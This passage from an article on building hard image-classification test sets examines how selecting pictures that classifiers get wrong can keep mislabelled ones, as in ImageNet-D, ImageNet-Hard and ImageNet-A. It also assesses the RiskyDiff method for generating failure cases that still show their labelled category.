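Zhang and colleagues selected pictures using one to eight models and found that the more models they used, the worse other models did on the selected pictures. They conclude that the pictures reveal failures common to many models. Label drift would produce the same pattern, because every classifier that can tell the two breeds apart would be marked wrong on a husky labelled "malamute".

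### The same rule on photographs

*Hard or Mislabeled?* also applied ImageNet-D's four-model rule to the ImageNet validation photographs, using the corrected labels from Volkov and colleagues. The rule kept 10.8% of the photographs. Of those, 41.4% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of the whole set.

These figures imply that about 40% of the wrongly labelled photographs and about 7% of the correctly labelled ones survived the selection. The 40% is well below the "nearly all" in the invented example. One likely reason is that the ResNet-50 learned from training labels with the same faults, so it would often classify a domestic ferret as a "black-footed ferret", matching the wrong label. If only 40% of the drifted pictures in the example survived, they would make up 20% of the kept pictures instead of 38%.

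The study kept only the photographs that all 66 of its supervised classifiers got wrong. The label was wrong for 61% of them. Such a selection is meant to find correctly labelled photographs of a single labelled object in which no model named anything that was there, but only 11% fit that description.

These results don't measure how accurate the labels in ImageNet-D are, because the test used photographs and left out the human check. They do show how much ImageNet-D relies on that check to catch wrong labels.

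### Checking after the selection

In the invented example of 10,000 pictures, if people find and remove 90% of the 300 drifted ones, 30 remain. If they check the whole pool, 30 of the 9,730 labels left are wrong, or 0.3%. If they check only the 785 selected pictures, 30 of the 515 left are wrong, or 5.8%. To bring that second rate down to 0.3%, they could miss only one of the 300.

Two sets of photographs chosen because classifiers got them wrong show how much checking the pictures matters. ImageNet-Hard leaves out 2,280 images with debatable labels, yet about a third of the images it took from ImageNet still had no correct label. For ImageNet-A, people picked out clear pictures of single objects after the automatic selection. An annotator for *Hard or Mislabeled?* later examined 200 of these pictures. Among those the annotator could decide on, 10% had wrong labels, about the same as in ImageNet.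 That is encouraging, although the annotator couldn't decide on 60 of the 200.

For ImageNet-D, graduate students checked the pictures first. Ten workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then said whether they could recognise the named object in each picture and whether the object shown could be used as one. The team threw out the answers of workers who failed control pictures, such as a ladle presented as a chair. It reports 91% agreement on a sample from the finished set.

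The agreement figure isn't an error rate, because the controls catch workers who aren't paying attention, not those who can tell a ladle from a chair but can't tell apart two similar kinds of bowl. Yes-or-no questions also make it easy to accept a similar class. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* asked annotators whether a photograph contained a given class. For nearly 40% of the photographs, annotators chose some other class at least as often as the ImageNet label. Some of those photographs contain several objects, so not every extra "yes" was a mistake.

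### Household objects and dogs

A good defence of ImageNet-D is that almost anyone can recognise a plunger, even on a badminton court. Even people who have practised on ImageNet do better on its objects than on its organisms, and there are few classes similar to a plunger that the generator could draw by mistake. The question about use also suits tools and furniture, since a ladle made of an unusual material can still serve soup.

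The results also give some support for the labels. CLIP's accuracy on the pool was 95.8%, so if CLIP names the new object whenever one appears, at most about 4% of the pictures with new backgrounds had drifted. In the finished set, MiniGPT-4 chose the prompt label over CLIP's wrong answer 72% of the time. CLIP's answer for a drifted picture would usually be the object shown, so MiniGPT-4's choices mean that most of the final labels are probably right.

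Household objects aren't always easy to verify, though. ImageNet-Hard includes photographs from ObjectNet, the source of ImageNet-D's class list. The annotator for *Hard or Mislabeled?* could decide on 32 of these photographs and judged the label wrong in 66% of them. ObjectNet's labels come from how people took the photographs, so some of these objects may have been correctly labelled but unrecognisable, which is nearly as bad as a wrong label for a classifier test.

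The same procedure would probably work much worse for dogs. Suppose that 6% of 10,000 dog pictures have drifted to another breed and that all the classifiers misclassify the same 10% of the rest. The selection keeps 600 drifted pictures and 940 good ones, so 39% have a false label, almost the same as before. But workers who don't know the breeds might catch only half of the drifted dogs, so 300 of the remaining 1,240 pictures, or 24%, would still have a false label. In the earlier example with household objects, only 3% of the labels would be false if workers caught 95% of the drifted pictures.

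The question about use would make this worse. A husky can pull a sled, so a worker could reasonably say it can be used as a malamute.

Class names would cause a separate problem. OpenCLIP recognised no redbone coonhounds under the short name "redbone". If the three CLIP models in the selection had the same difficulty, an ordinary picture of a redbone would enter the "hard" test unless the ResNet-50 classified it correctly. The kept pictures would have true labels, but the CLIP models' errors on them would come from a badly worded caption rather than a weakness to new backgrounds.

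A check for dogs would need people who know the breeds, and its control pictures should show huskies labelled "malamute" instead of ladles labelled "chair". The classifiers' predictions would also help, because a supposed malamute that all four classify as a husky is more worth checking than one that gets four unrelated predictions. In 71% of the photographs that all 66 classifiers got wrong, at least one classifier predicted something that was really there.

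The test stays hard even after strict checking. *Hard or Mislabeled?* started with 5,735 photographs that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong and kept the 444 that two separate relabelling projects had confirmed as showing only their labelled class. This step raised other models' average accuracy from 22% to only 44%.

### Steering the generator towards errors

A tester can steer the generator so that a chosen classifier fails, instead of generating many pictures and keeping the failures. But this can produce a different animal rather than a confusing picture of the right one. *Generating Risky Samples with Conformity Constraints via Diffusion Models* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the prompt "A photo of a cat". Steering without a constraint produces a tiger, which the classifier correctly identifies, although the picture's label is still "cat". The paper's method,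 RiskyDiff, is meant to produce a cat that the classifier mistakes for a tiger.

At each step of generation, RiskyDiff estimates what the finished picture will look like and gives that estimate a score:

score = classifier's loss on the label + λ × CLIP's match with the class name

The loss is high when the classifier gives the label a low probability. RiskyDiff then adjusts the noise estimate in the direction that raises the score. A setting called s controls the size of the adjustment, and λ controls the weight of the category constraint.

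To indicate the category, the generator also receives the class name and a CLIP embedding. RiskyDiff draws this embedding at random from a distribution fitted to the embeddings of real photographs of the class. A small network keeps only the embeddings likely to lead to classifier errors.

On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 misclassified 71.5% of RiskyDiff's pictures, compared with 65.1% for AdvDiffuser and 12.5% for AdvDiff, two earlier methods. These rates don't show whether the constraint works, because a cat that has become a tiger also counts as misclassified. Yu and colleagues show examples in which RiskyDiff's picture still contains a cat and the earlier methods' pictures don't, but they don't count how often this happened.

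As further evidence, they added the pictures to the training data for NICO++, a dataset of 60 categories photographed in different surroundings. A ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 82.9% to 85.1% in familiar surroundings and from 69.6% to 71.5% in new ones. In familiar surroundings, accuracy fell to 81.5% with AdvDiffuser's pictures and to 80.1% with AdvDiff's. Yu and colleagues attribute such losses to false labels. That explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, since poor picture quality could also harm training.

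Testing the pictures on other classifiers gives a better idea of how many labels were false. A picture that has turned into a tiger should fool nearly every good classifier, but one that exploits a single classifier's weakness may fool only that classifier. The ResNet-50 misclassified 40.2% of the NICO++ pictures that RiskyDiff had aimed at it, but a ViT-B/16 misclassified only 6.4% of them. The ViT-B/16 misclassified just under 8% of the pictures from the two earlier methods. Few pictures from any of the three methods can therefore have changed into another of the 60 categories, unless the ViT-B/16 often gave the old label anyway. This supports RiskyDiff, but it also suggests that false labels weren't the main problem with the earlier methods.

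The explicit CLIP constraint seems to have had a small effect at the strength the team chose (λ = 0.0001). The table shows how often the ResNet-50 was wrong on NICO++ as λ increased.

| λ | Pictures misclassified (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 41.3 |
| 0.0001 | 40.2 |
| 0.001 | 36.3 |
| 0.01 | 27.5 |
| 0.1 | 15.9 |

The error rate could be falling because a stronger constraint prevents more label drift, or because it makes every picture more typical of its class and so easier to classify. Distinguishing these explanations would require human labels at each setting. The team did look at pictures made with stronger steering towards errors, and found that many more lost their category once s exceeded 20, twice the value used for NICO++ and ImageNet.

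### Whether the constraint would hold between close breeds

The constraint probably wouldn't prevent label drift reliably, because it checks only one class name, like the CLIP filter that Vendrow and colleagues used. Turning a cat into a tiger should considerably lower the match with "cat", but the steering could replace a malamute with a husky and still satisfy both parts of the score.

Yu and colleagues suggest that their classifier mistook some cats for tigers because of the cats' colour and stripes. A striped cat is still a cat, but a similar change in colour could turn a timber wolf into a white wolf.

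This problem may affect one of the paper's ImageNet examples, in which the ResNet-50 classified pictures labelled "African wild dog" as a dingo or a Malinois (a Belgian shepherd dog). African wild dogs have patchy coats and large round ears, while dingoes are usually plain and sandy with pointed ears. If the steering removed the patches and sharpened the ears, "dingo" could be the better label. The paper doesn't report that anyone who knows these animals checked the pictures.

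The test on other classifiers is also much less reassuring for ImageNet than for NICO++. A ViT-B/16 misclassified 39.0% of the ImageNet pictures that RiskyDiff generated to fool the ResNet-50. About half of that could be ordinary error, since the same type of model gets 19% of ImageNet's photographs wrong, but drift between similar classes could account for much of the rest. The team didn't repeat the training experiment on ImageNet.

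A stricter constraint could require the picture to match "malamute" better than "Siberian husky" or any other similar breed. CLIP would then have to tell the breeds apart reliably, including in snow. The method would also reject any genuine malamute that CLIP misclassified as a husky, so it would miss any error that CLIP shares with the classifier under test.
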